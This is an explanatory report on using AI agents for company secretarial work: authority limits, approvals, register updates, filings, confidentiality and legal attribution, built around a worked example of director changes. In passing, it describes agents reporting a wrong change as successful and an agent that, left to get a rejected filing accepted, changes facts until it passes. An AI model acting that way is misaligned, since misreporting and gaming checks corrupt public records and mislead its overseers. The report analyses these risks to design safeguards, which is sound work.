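# AI agents in company governance: authority limits, approvals, audit logs and incident response

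## From drafting text to changing company records

Corporate governance is how a company makes decisions, records them and is held accountable for them. Much of it is paperwork, which people now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and summarise. An AI agent, which is software built on a language model, can also plan steps and carry them out using tools, which are functions it can call to read or change other systems. For example, an agent with a tool called "update director record" can change who is listed as a director in the company's own records.

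### The board, its secretary and the records

A board of directors directs a company and is legally responsible for it. The board makes decisions at meetings and leaves managers to carry out most of them. The company's written rules, called the delegation of authority, set out who may decide or sign what, and up to what limit. For example, a finance director might sign contracts worth up to £1 million and take anything larger to the board.

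The company secretary, or a whole team in a large group, runs the board's meetings, keeps the company's records and makes its filings. In *Governance today means the King codes plus ChatGPT*, Bagwandeen (2026) describes this work as converting principle into practice. Somebody has to turn a legal duty into an agenda item, a control or a written decision.

The secretary's minutes record what a meeting discussed and decided. They are a summary rather than a transcript, as an article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq points out, and the secretary knows the people well enough to tell a passing remark from an objection. The action log lists the tasks agreed at the meeting, each with an owner and a due date. A register is a formal record, kept by the company or a public registry, of facts about the company such as who its directors or members are. A statutory filing is a document that the law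 requires the company to deliver to the registry, such as a notice that a director has left. Groups with many subsidiaries usually keep all this information in an entity management system, a database of each company's details, officers and filings.

Minutes and action logs mostly stay inside the company. Banks, regulators and trading partners look at the public register, and they act on it without checking with anyone who attended the meeting.

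### How an agent works

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026) as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the framework lists the usual parts. A language model takes in and produces text. Standing instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or stored documents, and tools connect the agent to other systems. The agent also has controls, such as access restrictions and human approvals, and a log of what happened.

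A model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to carry out any changes to company records. Suppose the request is to record a director's resignation, with her letter attached. The program sends the model its instructions, the request, the letter and anything relevant from memory. The model returns a short plan followed by a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to put into it. This first call is to search the entity management system for the director. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again, including the director's record, and produces a second call to update that record with an end date of 31 March. The program runs this call too and adds the database's confirmation. The cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another call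 or the program reaches its limit on steps.

This loop handles searches and changes in the same way unless somebody builds in a distinction. According to IMDA, an agent may call a tool that does not exist, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a non-existent tool should produce an error message, but a call to the right tool with the wrong date may succeed. The database can check that the value is a date but cannot compare it with the letter, and the agent will tell the user that the change succeeded.

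### What an agent can do and how far it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for those tools. For example, an agent may be confined to a sealed-off test area, or it may also reach the company's internal systems or outside services, and it may be able only to read there or also to write. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal. It depends on how closely people are involved and on the agent's instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves less to decide than "use your judgment" does.

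An agent can have a lot of autonomy and little action-space, or the reverse. An agent that drafts minutes from a recording overnight, in whatever structure it judges best, has a good deal of autonomy but almost no action-space. An agent that can write to the entity management system, but only by a fixed procedure and with a person's consent at each step, has a large action-space but little autonomy. Action-space matters more for the safety of a register, because an agent with no route to the register cannot put a wrong date into it, however freely it plans.

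IMDA gives four levels of human involvement, which it adapted from work at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The last column of the table below applies them to a single change in a director's record.

| Level | When a person must approve | The change to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Waits for approval |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database; the person can also step in at any time | Waits for approval |
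| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures only, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | Goes through, unless the company has classed it as critical |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions afterwards | Goes through |

A company secretary should look hardest at the line between the middle two levels. In IMDA's examples, an agent at the "collaborate" level needs a person's approval for any write to a database. At the next level, it needs approval only for actions on the scale of deleting the database, so it could probably change a single date without approval. Whether that change is trivial depends on what the date field is for, which the agent's supplier is unlikely to know.

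An agent's action-space can also be much wider than it appears from a list of its tools. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can scroll, click and type to reach anything a person could reach from the same machine. A company secretary who lets one work in her logged-in browser effectively gives it her own access, including to any registry website where she files.

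### One wrong date in two places

Suppose the director's letter gives 31 March as her last day and the agent produces 31 May.

In draft minutes, this kind of error is a nuisance. The secretary, who was at the meeting, reads the draft, as do the chair and the other directors before they approve it. In Pinsent Masons' *AI ‘can be a governance enabler’ for company secretaries*, Gary Gray, who advises on company secretarial matters at the law firm, recommends this kind of cross-check before minutes circulate. Somebody corrects "May" to "March" before anything outside the document has changed.

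If an agent enters the same wrong date in the entity management system as the end of her appointment, other documents will show her as a director for two months after she has left. The list of people who may sign for the company, the group's structure chart and the form that the secretary's team will send to the registry all draw on that field. The company may file late and with the wrong date, and a bank may go on accepting her signature. The mistake is the same in both cases, but the consequences differ for four reasons.

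A change to a company database takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a draft has no force until the board approves it, perhaps weeks later. IMDA warns that agents work so fast that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. An agent can also repeat one error across many records. Where a tired clerk who misreads 04/05 as 5 April gets one record wrong, an agent may enter the wrong date for sixty subsidiaries in a morning.

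The error also spreads. In IMDA's supply-chain example, one invented stock figure sets off a string of wrong orders. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which one agent passes invented output to others, which treat it as true. In company records, once the signatory list and the draft filing have both copied the wrong date, anyone who checks them against the database finds that all three agree, which normally counts as evidence that the date is right.

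Some effects of changing a company record may be irreversible, even if the field itself is easy to correct. A supplier who calls such a change "fully reversible" is right only about the field. Under IMDA's stricter test, a change is hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, and an email to an outside party is harder to take back than a calendar meeting. If a bank has already relied on a public filing, correcting the filing does not undo that reliance.

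Finally, nobody reads an agent's output before it is used. The five countries' agencies define generative AI as commonly producing text and images for people to use or act on, and agentic AI as planning and acting without requiring a person to intervene. When AI only wrote drafts, someone had to read each one to use it, and this served as a safeguard that nobody had designed. A company that moves to agents loses that safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

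Software has written to company records for years. In July 2026 the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries, published an analysis of 316 company secretarial tasks. *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026) puts 56 of them, about 18%, under "programmatic automation". These are routine filings, annual confirmation statements and renewals that run on fixed rules with little or no generative AI. Like an agent, such software can change a record immediately and pass the change to other systems without anyone reading it. But it moves a value that a person has already entered, and it does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a company can test it thoroughly in advance. An agent has to take the value from prose, for example by working out from a letter which of three dates is the last day in office.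 Until now, the person who typed that date into the system had also read the letter.

### How far governance teams have gone

Most of the survey evidence concerns drafting, and the oldest of it is already dated. In summer 2024 the GC100, the association of general counsel and company secretaries of FTSE 100 companies, polled listed and large private companies about using AI to take minutes. Mondaq reports that 8% had done so, but does not give the number of respondents. On AI in the boardroom more generally, 36% were in favour, 37% were against and 27% were undecided.

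Board Agenda's *Company secretaries lack trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported the widely repeated figure that 74% of more than 600 company secretaries worried about AI's accuracy. According to the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the "more than 600" are responses to two member surveys, conducted in spring and autumn 2024. Some members may have answered both, and neither survey is strong evidence of views in 2026.

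By spring 2026, UK governance teams had largely lost their reluctance to try AI. *The Governance Market Survey 2026* (2026), produced by the recruitment firm The Core Partnership with the institute, collected 971 responses from UK governance professionals between 30 March and 31 May. Of those who answered the question, 93% said their teams used AI regularly, used it occasionally or were exploring it. The figure therefore includes teams that may not yet have used AI. Respondents described using it for drafting, summarising, research, briefing notes and reviewing long documents, all of which produce text for a person to read.

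Directors also use AI, sometimes without telling the corporate secretary. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies in which 82% had used AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. They used it mainly to learn about technical subjects and prepare for meetings. In March and April, Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, mostly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, from 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the 73 public-company respondents who answered a question about AI use in meeting-related work, 71% did not know whether their boards had used it.

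Pinsent Masons reports a survey in which the software company Board Intelligence asked more than 400 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs how they expected boards to change. All worked at companies with turnover above £50 million. Only 8% thought AI would require a complete rethink of the board, and 40% expected minor adjustments or no meaningful change over five years. These are opinions about board decision-making, so they don't show which AI tools company secretariats have installed.

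Very few companies report using agents that act. In Deloitte's survey, one of the 73 public-company respondents (about 1%) and none of the 12 private-company respondents chose "automating board/committee action tracking and follow-up", which is among the mildest things an agent could do to a governance record. The question covered use by boards and committees, so it may have missed tools that a secretary's team runs for itself.

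Dotto is harder to interpret because it describes AI use in two different ways. The study drew on 16 roundtables with 61 participants and a survey of roughly 100 governance professionals, about 73 of whom answered most questions. In one chapter, participants describe AI that monitors regulation, triggers workflows and carries out multi-step processes before any person intervenes. The closing synthesis calls AI a "situational productivity layer" that improves drafting, summaries and reporting. These descriptions can both be true of different organisations, but the survey did not count the organisations in which an agent changes a register. Its other figures favour the more modest description, with 45 of 73 respondents saying that no more than a quarter of their AI pilots had spread across the organisation. The survey question closest to company records asked about using AI to manage the mandatory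 identity checks for directors. Seven respondents said they would, 28 were considering it and 38 said no.

Companies as a whole report far more use of agents. KPMG found "significant adoption" at 35% of UK organisations, up from 30% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*. *What does agentic AI mean for boards?* (Patel, 2026) cites a PwC survey of 300 senior executives in which 79% said their companies were already adopting agents. These figures cover all uses, including customer service and coding, so they don't show how widely agents are used in the secretary's office. Patel writes for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards. The company's product chief says in the article that it does not yet let AI make changes entirely by itself. He also thinks staff in any organisation are almost certainly building their own agents, some of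 them unsupervised, but nobody has counted those either. In *Governance and Compliance* (2025), the institute's magazine, its editor guessed last December that frontline use beyond chatbots and apps was still very limited and that agents would go mainstream "all of a sudden".

The state of company records may be slowing this shift. The Core Partnership found many teams still working from spreadsheets, shared drives and manual trackers. In a survey of 309 senior practitioners who look after the legal compliance of group companies, reported by FutureCIO (2026), only 19% had a near-real-time view of their obligations. The survey came from Diligent, which sells software for this purpose, so the figure warrants some caution. Still, an agent cannot spread a wrong date between unconnected systems. As companies connect their systems, usually for good reasons, the same error will reach more records.

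## Carrying a board decision into action lists, registers and filings

In this invented example, a UK group has 40 subsidiaries, and its finance director, Ruth Palmer, sits on the boards of 12 of them. In early March 2027 she writes that she will leave all 12 boards on 31 March, and the group chooses David Evans to replace her on each from 1 April. The 12 departures and 12 appointments make 24 changes in total.

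The group owns all the shares in eleven of these companies, and their boards can appoint a director. The twelfth is a joint venture with another business. Under its articles of association, the company's rulebook, the two shareholders appoint its directors. By mid-March the company secretary therefore has Palmer's letter, eleven sets of signed minutes and one signed shareholders' resolution.

Somebody now has to assign the follow-up tasks, change 24 entries in the entity management system, send 24 notices to Companies House, the UK's public registry, and get the bank to change who may sign on 12 accounts. Besides the tasks, that makes 60 changes, each of which needs the right company, person and date. None is difficult, but with so many it is easy to make a mistake.

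Schwartz (2026), in *Rethink subsidiary management with agentic AI*, writes that this chain can take days or weeks by hand. In her example, an officer of a distant subsidiary resigns, and the news appears in the HR system or a local lawyer's email weeks before the governance team hears of it. Meanwhile, filings go out with the wrong names, and the company may breach a loan agreement without anyone noticing. Schwartz works in marketing at Diligent, which sells an agent for the job, and she gives no figures. The delay she describes is believable, but an agent that starts work when someone uploads a document will not shorten it.

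### Assigning the actions

The agent reads the signed minutes, picks out each decision and writes a task with an owner, a due date and the relevant minute number. It looks up the owner in the staff directory, adds the task to the action log and sends a notice. To do this, it uses the board portal (the software through which directors receive their papers), the directory, the task tool and email.

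A task has no legal effect, so Palmer leaves on 31 March whether or not anyone has a task to record it. But a task assigned to the wrong person uses up time before the legal deadline for the filings.

Relying on job titles is a common way to assign a task to the wrong person. Suppose the minutes read "finance director to update the bank". An agent that looks up the title in March would assign the task to Palmer, who will not be there to finish it. It might also pick the group's finance director when the board meant the subsidiary's. Asking each owner to accept the task catches most of these mistakes with little effort, because people are quick to refuse work that is not theirs.

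An agent can also mistake a discussion for a decision. One of the boards might have discussed appointing Evans to the board of the group's property company as well, without deciding to do so. The minutes would record that the directors "considered" the appointment, and from that an agent could produce a 25th change, with an owner and due date, that looked like any other task. Secretaries can guard against this by numbering the resolutions and listing them separately, so that the agent takes tasks only from the list.

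Diligent (2026) announced an "AI Board Member" that joins meetings, takes the minutes, assigns action items and follows up on them. If an agent issues tasks straight from the meeting, they go out before the chair has confirmed what the board decided. But waiting for approved minutes takes too long, because many boards approve them only at the next meeting, perhaps three months later, and the Companies House notices are due within 14 days. A sensible compromise is for the chair to confirm a short list of decisions within a day or two, with the agent's tasks remaining suggestions until then.

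### Updating registers and filing the changes

An agent working from old templates or guidance may get the rules on company registers wrong, because the law changed recently. Since 18 November 2025, according to Companies House's *Changes to company registers*, UK companies have not had to keep their own registers of directors, directors' home addresses, secretaries or people with significant control (the individuals who ultimately own or control a company). They must still send this information to Companies House and keep it up to date. The public now relies on the filed records, as Gateley's *Company registers and filings* explains. Penningtons' *Companies House confirms local statutory registers for directors secretaries and PSCs* advises that a company must retain its old registers for as long as it exists.

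Every company must now hold its own register of members, which lists the shareholders, at its registered office or a single alternative address, and make it available for the public to view. Private companies used to be able to keep this register at Companies House instead, but Companies House withdrew that option on 26 January 2026. Other internal registers, such as the register of share transfers, also remain.

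These records have different legal effects. Under the Companies Act 2006, a person becomes a member partly by being entered in the register of members, so an agent that changes an entry there may put someone's ownership in doubt. A director's position does not depend on an entry in the same way. Palmer leaves under the terms of her letter, and Evans joins under the resolution that appointed him. The list of directors in the entity management system is therefore now a working copy with no special legal status, although almost everyone in the group will use it to find out who the directors are.

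The filing matters to outsiders because, under the same Act, a company generally cannot rely on a change of director against another party until Companies House has published notice of it, unless that party already knew. If Palmer signs a supply contract on 5 April and the supplier saw her listed as a director on the public register that morning, the group may struggle to argue that she had no power to sign.

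The company has 14 days to notify Companies House of each change, and delivering a false notice can be an offence. The period starts on the date of the change, so if the secretary learns of it three weeks later, the deadline has passed before the agent starts. Evans must also verify his identity before the group can file his appointments. He does this once and receives a personal code, which he uses for all 12 companies.

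For each company, the agent reads the letter and the resolution, finds the company and the two people in the entity management system, and enters an end date for Palmer and a start date for Evans. It then fills in two notices, sends them to Companies House once a person has approved them, and stores the acceptances.

Suppose the group employs another David Evans, who already sits on the boards of three other subsidiaries. A search by name returns both men, and the one with existing directorships looks like the better match. The agent could file the wrong man's appointment to 12 boards. Each identity code belongs to one person, so checking it might expose the mistake, unless the agent copied the code from the wrong man's record.

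An agent can get dates wrong in a similar way. The boards met on 12 March and appointed Evans from 1 April. If the agent uses the meeting date, the records will show him as a director nearly three weeks early, while Palmer is still in office. The folder may also hold an earlier draft of the resolution with a start date of 15 April. Both the draft and the signed version are well-formed and name the right person and company, so the agent needs a rule to use only the signed version.

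### Who may file, and where

As of December 2026, a person who files on behalf of a UK company does not have to verify their identity to do so. Mondaq's *Company Law* reports that Companies House has delayed this requirement from November 2026 to November 2027 at the earliest and will give at least six months' notice. Companies House will be able to reject documents delivered by disqualified directors from the end of 2026 at the earliest.

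Outside firms face a separate registration scheme. Companies House's *Being an authorised corporate service provider* explains that, for now, only firms that verify clients' identities for Companies House need to register as authorised providers. A UK government fact sheet states that eventually only authorised providers will be able to file for clients. To qualify, a firm must be supervised by a UK anti-money-laundering body. Companies House's *Authorised Corporate Service Providers* gives November 2026 as the earliest start for the filing restriction, but that date appears to be outdated because of the later delay. An agent that looked up the rule on that page could easily act on that date.

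Companies House also calls these providers "authorised agents", a term that covers businesses and sole traders but not software. An AI agent has no standing of its own at the registry, so it files through the account of a person or a firm. To file online, it also needs each company's authentication code, which Companies House treats as equivalent to an officer's signature. An agent with the codes for 12 companies can in effect sign for all of them.

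From April 2028 companies must use commercial software to file their accounts, but they will still be able to update director details through the Companies House website, according to the notice reproduced in WiredGov's *Companies House update to accounts filing from April 2028*. A group that blocks its agent from the filing software therefore still has to consider whether the agent can file these updates through a browser.

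None of this applies in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated. A Delaware corporation does not notify the state separately when a director leaves. It lists its directors in an annual report, due by 1 March. If Palmer also sat on the board of a Delaware subsidiary, an agent following the UK rule would look for a form that does not exist. An agent that checked the state's record for current directors might be reading a list almost a year old. People who deal with such a company usually ask its secretary for a certificate naming the current directors and officers, so the company's own minutes matter more as evidence than they do in the UK.

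### Filing proposals for decision

The bank relies on the mandate, the document in which a company tells it who may operate an account. Until each company changes its mandate, the bank may keep accepting Palmer's signature, whatever Companies House shows. Banks commonly ask for a board resolution before changing a mandate, so the secretary's team has 12 more proposals to file.

For each proposal, the agent works out which body has the power to decide, using the delegation of authority, the articles and any shareholders' agreement. It fills in the names and limits on the current template. Then it checks the date of the next meeting and the deadline for papers, adds the proposal to the agenda in the board portal and notifies the directors.

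Filing a proposal starts a formal process, though it doesn't decide the proposal. The filing may count as notice of a meeting's business, and if that notice is defective, someone may later challenge the decision.

An agent is most likely to choose the wrong approving body for the joint venture. The other eleven boards can change their own bank mandates, but the joint venture's shareholders have agreed that both of them must approve any change of signatory. An agent that has just filed eleven identical proposals is likely to follow the pattern and send the twelfth to the joint venture's board. The directors may pass it and the bank may act on it, which would give the other shareholder grounds for complaint.

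If the two shareholders decide at a general meeting, a private company must normally give them at least 14 clear days' notice, and its articles may require more. Board meetings have no single statutory notice period, so reasonable notice depends on the articles and ordinary practice. A portal may accept an upload an hour before the meeting, so notice has to be checked before the agent files the paper. If too little time remains, the company should hold a later meeting or use a written resolution instead of submitting the paper late.

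Old drafts do the most damage in proposals because the directors may approve them. Suppose the final paper allows Evans to sign alone up to £50,000, but an earlier draft set the limit at £500,000. The directors read the final paper by email, then sign the earlier draft as the resolution because the agent has put that version in the portal. The £500,000 limit is now a genuine board decision, although the directors meant to approve £50,000. The agent should file each document by its version number, and the directors should be able to see that number on the page.

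### Moving the data safely

Most of these errors occur in copying a fact from one record to another. The group can reduce them by deciding in advance which source to treat as authoritative for each fact.

| Fact | Source that settles it |
|---|---|
| Palmer's last day | Her signed letter |
| Evans's appointment and start date | The signed minutes or, for the joint venture, the signed shareholders' resolution |
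| What the public can see about the directors | Companies House |
| Who the shareholders are | The company's own register of members |
| Who may sign on the account | The mandate that the bank has accepted |

Every other copy follows the source, and no copy may overwrite it. This matters most when two systems update each other automatically. On the evening of 1 April, the entity management system shows that Palmer has left, but Companies House still lists her because it has not yet processed the notice. If a nightly update treats Companies House as correct, it will list her again as a director on 12 boards. The entity management system therefore needs separate fields for the date a change takes effect and its filing status. If it has only one field, updated when the registry accepts the filing, it will show her as a director for days after she has left.

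Names are unreliable identifiers when moving data. Two people can share a name, as the two David Evanses do, and groups often have companies whose names differ by one word or a number in brackets. A company number stays the same when the company changes its name, and the group can assign each person a permanent number. The tool that updates a director record should accept only these numbers. An agent that has only a name then has to search for the right person first, and if the search returns two people, it stops and asks.

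Before writing to a record, the software should check that nobody has changed it since the agent read it. Each record carries a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of Evans's record at 10:00. At 10:05 a colleague corrects his date of birth, creating version 8. At 10:10 the agent submits an update marked as based on version 7. The database rejects it, and the agent has to read the record again. Without the check, an agent that saves the whole record would restore the old date of birth, and neither the agent nor the colleague would be warned.

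Duplicate submissions need a separate safeguard. Each of the 24 filings gets one reference, built from the company number, the person's number, the type of change and its date. The filing software keeps a list of used references and will not send a filing whose reference is already on it. The agent must use the same reference when it retries a filing, because the software would treat a new reference as a new filing and send the change twice.

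All this is most useful when something breaks halfway. For each company, the work might have five steps:

1. Save the signed papers and open the tasks.
2. Enter both changes in the entity management system.
3. Send the two notices to Companies House.
4. Record that Companies House has accepted them.
5. Send the bank the new mandate.

At the seventh company, the connection drops after the program sends the notices but before it receives a reply, so the notices may not have arrived. Starting again from the beginning would duplicate the tasks and possibly the filings. Undoing the first two steps would also be wrong, because Palmer has left and the record is correct. The six companies already finished need no further action.

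The agent should instead mark the two filings as "sent, result unknown" and check their status with Companies House. If the registry has accepted them, the work resumes at step 4. If they never arrived, the software sends them again under the same references. If the registry has rejected them, a person needs to read the reason, because an agent left to get a form accepted may start changing facts until it succeeds. Work on the other five companies can continue in the meantime, but if the same fault hits the next one, the whole run should pause.

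There is a case for removing Palmer's power to sign at the bank immediately, so that a dropped connection doesn't leave her able to sign for another week. But if the account needs two signatures and she is one of only two people who can give them, removing her before the bank accepts Evans would stop every payment, including payroll. The treasurer should choose the order before the run begins, because the program can't determine it from a list of steps. A private company must also have at least one director, so if Palmer is the only director on any of these boards, Evans has to join before Palmer leaves.

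### Keeping board papers confidential on the way

Access to a board portal is usually tightly restricted, while a task tool may be open to hundreds of staff and a few contractors. When an agent copies a paragraph of minutes into a task to give the owner background, all of those people may be able to read it.

Legal advice needs the most care. Legal professional privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers from opponents in court and from most regulators. Lewis Silkin's *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026) warns that a communication that is no longer confidential almost certainly can't be privileged. Even mentioning the substance of the advice in an unprivileged document can sometimes lose the protection. For example, if the minutes record counsel's advice on Palmer's exit payment, an agent that writes "pay by 31 March, as counsel thinks the claim is strong" in a task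 has put the substance of that advice in an unprivileged document.

Inside information is unpublished information that would probably move a company's share price. If the parent company is listed and Palmer is also its finance director, her departure could be inside information until the parent announces it. Everyone who can see the action log would learn of it from twelve tasks headed "Resignation of R. Palmer". A listed company must also keep a list of the people with access to inside information, and it cannot do that accurately if an agent copies the information elsewhere.

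Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* gives a US example of a well-meaning director, Sam, who leaks the same kind of material by hand. The company's approved AI tool is unavailable on his phone, so he prepares on the way to a meeting by typing the details of a secret acquisition into his personal ChatGPT account. Later he has an AI program listen while the board discusses a whistleblower's complaint. OnBoard (2026), a vendor of board software, reports from its own survey that 92% of directors had used AI for board tasks in the previous six months, mainly through consumer tools, and that 63% sat on boards with no formal AI policy. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, also describes boards using AI on their papers, often without a policy. Some board papers have therefore probably left the portal before any agent handles them.

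The best protection is to put less of the board's information into the tasks. A task can read "File director changes for company 7 by 7 April, see minute 6.2", with a link that opens only for people who may read the minutes. Before the announcement, even the minute number may reveal too much, and the tasks can wait until it is made. The agent's memory, its log and the subject lines of its emails need the same care, because each can hold another copy of the information. In its November 2026 guidance on digital boardrooms, as summarised in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (2026), the Chartered Governance Institute asks boards to give access only on a need-to-know basis and to understand what records their technology creates.

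Personal data needs similar limits. Diligent's entity management software can report which directors have identity codes, but it does not let users save that report among their working documents (Brady, 2026, *Govern smarter, move faster*). An agent that copied the codes into a task or chat message would defeat the purpose of that restriction.

### What the vendors say their agents do

Diligent, Board Intelligence and Athennian all sell software for parts of this work, and all three say that a person reviews what the AI proposes. These are the vendors' own claims, and the product descriptions include no error rates.

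Diligent has the most detailed account. *One workflow from documents to decisions* (Brady, 2026), published in April, describes a feature that reads an uploaded appointment letter, extracts the person, company, role and dates, and checks them against existing records. The user sees a pre-filled appointment beside the original document and can edit it, approve it or save it as pending. Someone with the right permissions can put it into effect with one click. By June, users could upload ten documents at once and review each proposed action.

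Brady writes that when a registry accepts an electronic filing, the software changes the event from "pending" to "actioned", updates the company record and the compliance dates, and logs what it did, without anyone having to click again. This removes a chore and a common source of stale records, but a wrong date that passed the earlier review also enters the record without another check.

Board Intelligence's *Entity management, built for the AI era* describes software that can start a whole workflow from one event, with tasks assigned and "key steps handled for you". The software shows each change proposed from a document next to its exact source, so a reviewer can tell whether the change came from a signed resolution or a draft. It also offers a two-way link with Companies House. A buyer should ask which record takes precedence when the two disagree, and what happens while a filing is awaiting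 acceptance.

Britt (2026) reports in *What AI Agents Look Like When They’re Built for Governance Work* that Athennian's software extracts changes in appointments and signing authority from board resolutions and prepares them for review. It can also compare existing records with the documents behind them. Britt does not explain whether the reviewer approves changes one at a time or in bulk, which would matter a lot with 24 changes to review.

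It is less clear how much of Diligent's wider system customers can buy. Brady described the appointment feature as live in April and called it the Subsidiary Governance Agent. In the same month, Diligent used that name for a much larger system that would prepare board packs, minutes, approvals and filings across hundreds of companies. Diligent expected to make its new agents, including the AI Board Member, generally available in the autumn. Customers could try the agents through an early-adopter programme, but their access would end on 30 September unless they signed an order.

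At its September launch, Diligent (2026) announced agents for risk management and internal audit, and another to coordinate them. It did not mention the subsidiary agent or the AI Board Member, and the general release of both remains unconfirmed as of December 2026. A company that wants such an agent to handle its own 24 changes should ask to see it process a resignation as well as an appointment, because Brady's description of the live feature covers only appointments.

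## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the agent handling Ruth Palmer's departure picks the wrong David Evans, and Companies House publishes his name as a director of 12 companies. A member of the secretary's team approved the notices, and a supplier built the software. The law can hold the team member, the supplier, the companies and their directors responsible, but not the agent.

### Two meanings of "agent"

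In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, called the principal, such as a solicitor who settles a claim for a client. The agent can commit the principal to a contract, owes the principal duties of loyalty and care, and may have to pay for exceeding that authority. Only a legal person can be an agent in this sense, meaning a human being or a body such as a company that can own property, owe money and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owes the group no duties and the group cannot sue it.

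Courts therefore have to decide whose act the program's output was, a question lawyers call attribution. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, and its drafters regarded such a program as a tool. If a company's computer orders stock whenever supplies run low, the order is the company's act, just as if an employee had typed it. Under the Massachusetts version, published in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew of it or read the terms. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt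 the definition.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. The official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. A court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected.

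An optional article limits this last rule. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For example, a bank might be unable to rely on a mandate that raised Evans's limit from £50,000 to £50 million.

Attribution is also separate from liability. Once a court attributes an action to the company, other law determines whether the company owes anyone money. UNCITRAL adds that using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from complying with the law.

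Neither text covers much of a company's own records. The Model Law covers making and performing contracts, so it could apply to a bank mandate but not to a date in the entity management system. The American Act covers only dealings between two or more persons and the internal accounting records that relate to them.

### What two cases decided

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange short of price data, and a trading program owned by a firm called B2C2 sold one currency for another at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and later argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price. To succeed, it had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the program made them.

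In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the making of the contract. The answer would have been different if he had designed the program to exploit such mistakes, or had later learned of one and let the program keep running. He had done neither, and four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that the fifth, Lord Mance, would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

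The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. Such a program always produces the same output from the same input, so a court can work back from the output to what the programmer intended. Nobody programmed an AI agent to choose the wrong Evans, and no reported case appears to have decided whose knowledge counts when such an agent makes a contract. But the point about later knowledge is easy to apply to agents, so a secretary who learns that the agent is misreading dates and leaves it running will find it hard to blame the software.

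The second case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, involved much less money. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada said it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

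The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. The decision does not bind other courts. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) also notes that the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about the chatbot's design or who had programmed it. The decision therefore offers little guidance on the liability of a company that tested its system carefully, or on how a company and its supplier should share the loss.

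For company records, the nearest parallel is a bank asking the group's agent who may sign for a company and relying on a wrong answer. If the wrong name never leaves the entity management system, no outsider relies on it, so nobody has a claim of this kind.

Company law has its own remedies for errors in registers, and they seldom depend on who made the entry. If a UK company's register of members wrongly includes or omits someone, that person can ask a court to correct it, and the court can also order the company to pay damages. The Companies Act makes no exception for entries made by software.

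### What directors may delegate and what they keep

Under the standard articles for UK private companies, directors may delegate their powers to a person or a committee. An agent is neither, so the board has to delegate the power to file director changes to the company secretary, who may then use an agent to file them. The delegation of authority should name the secretary and state whether they may use an agent. An agent cannot be a director either, even if it is sold under a name like Diligent's "AI Board Member". In Delaware every director must be a human being, and a UK company must have at least one human director.

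The board must make some decisions itself. For example, UK directors must approve the annual accounts, and a Delaware board must approve a merger agreement before the shareholders vote on it. An agent can prepare the papers for either decision.

UK directors must still supervise work they delegate. The Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and sets a higher standard for directors with greater knowledge. A director who used to run a software company may therefore have to ask harder questions about an agent than her colleagues do.

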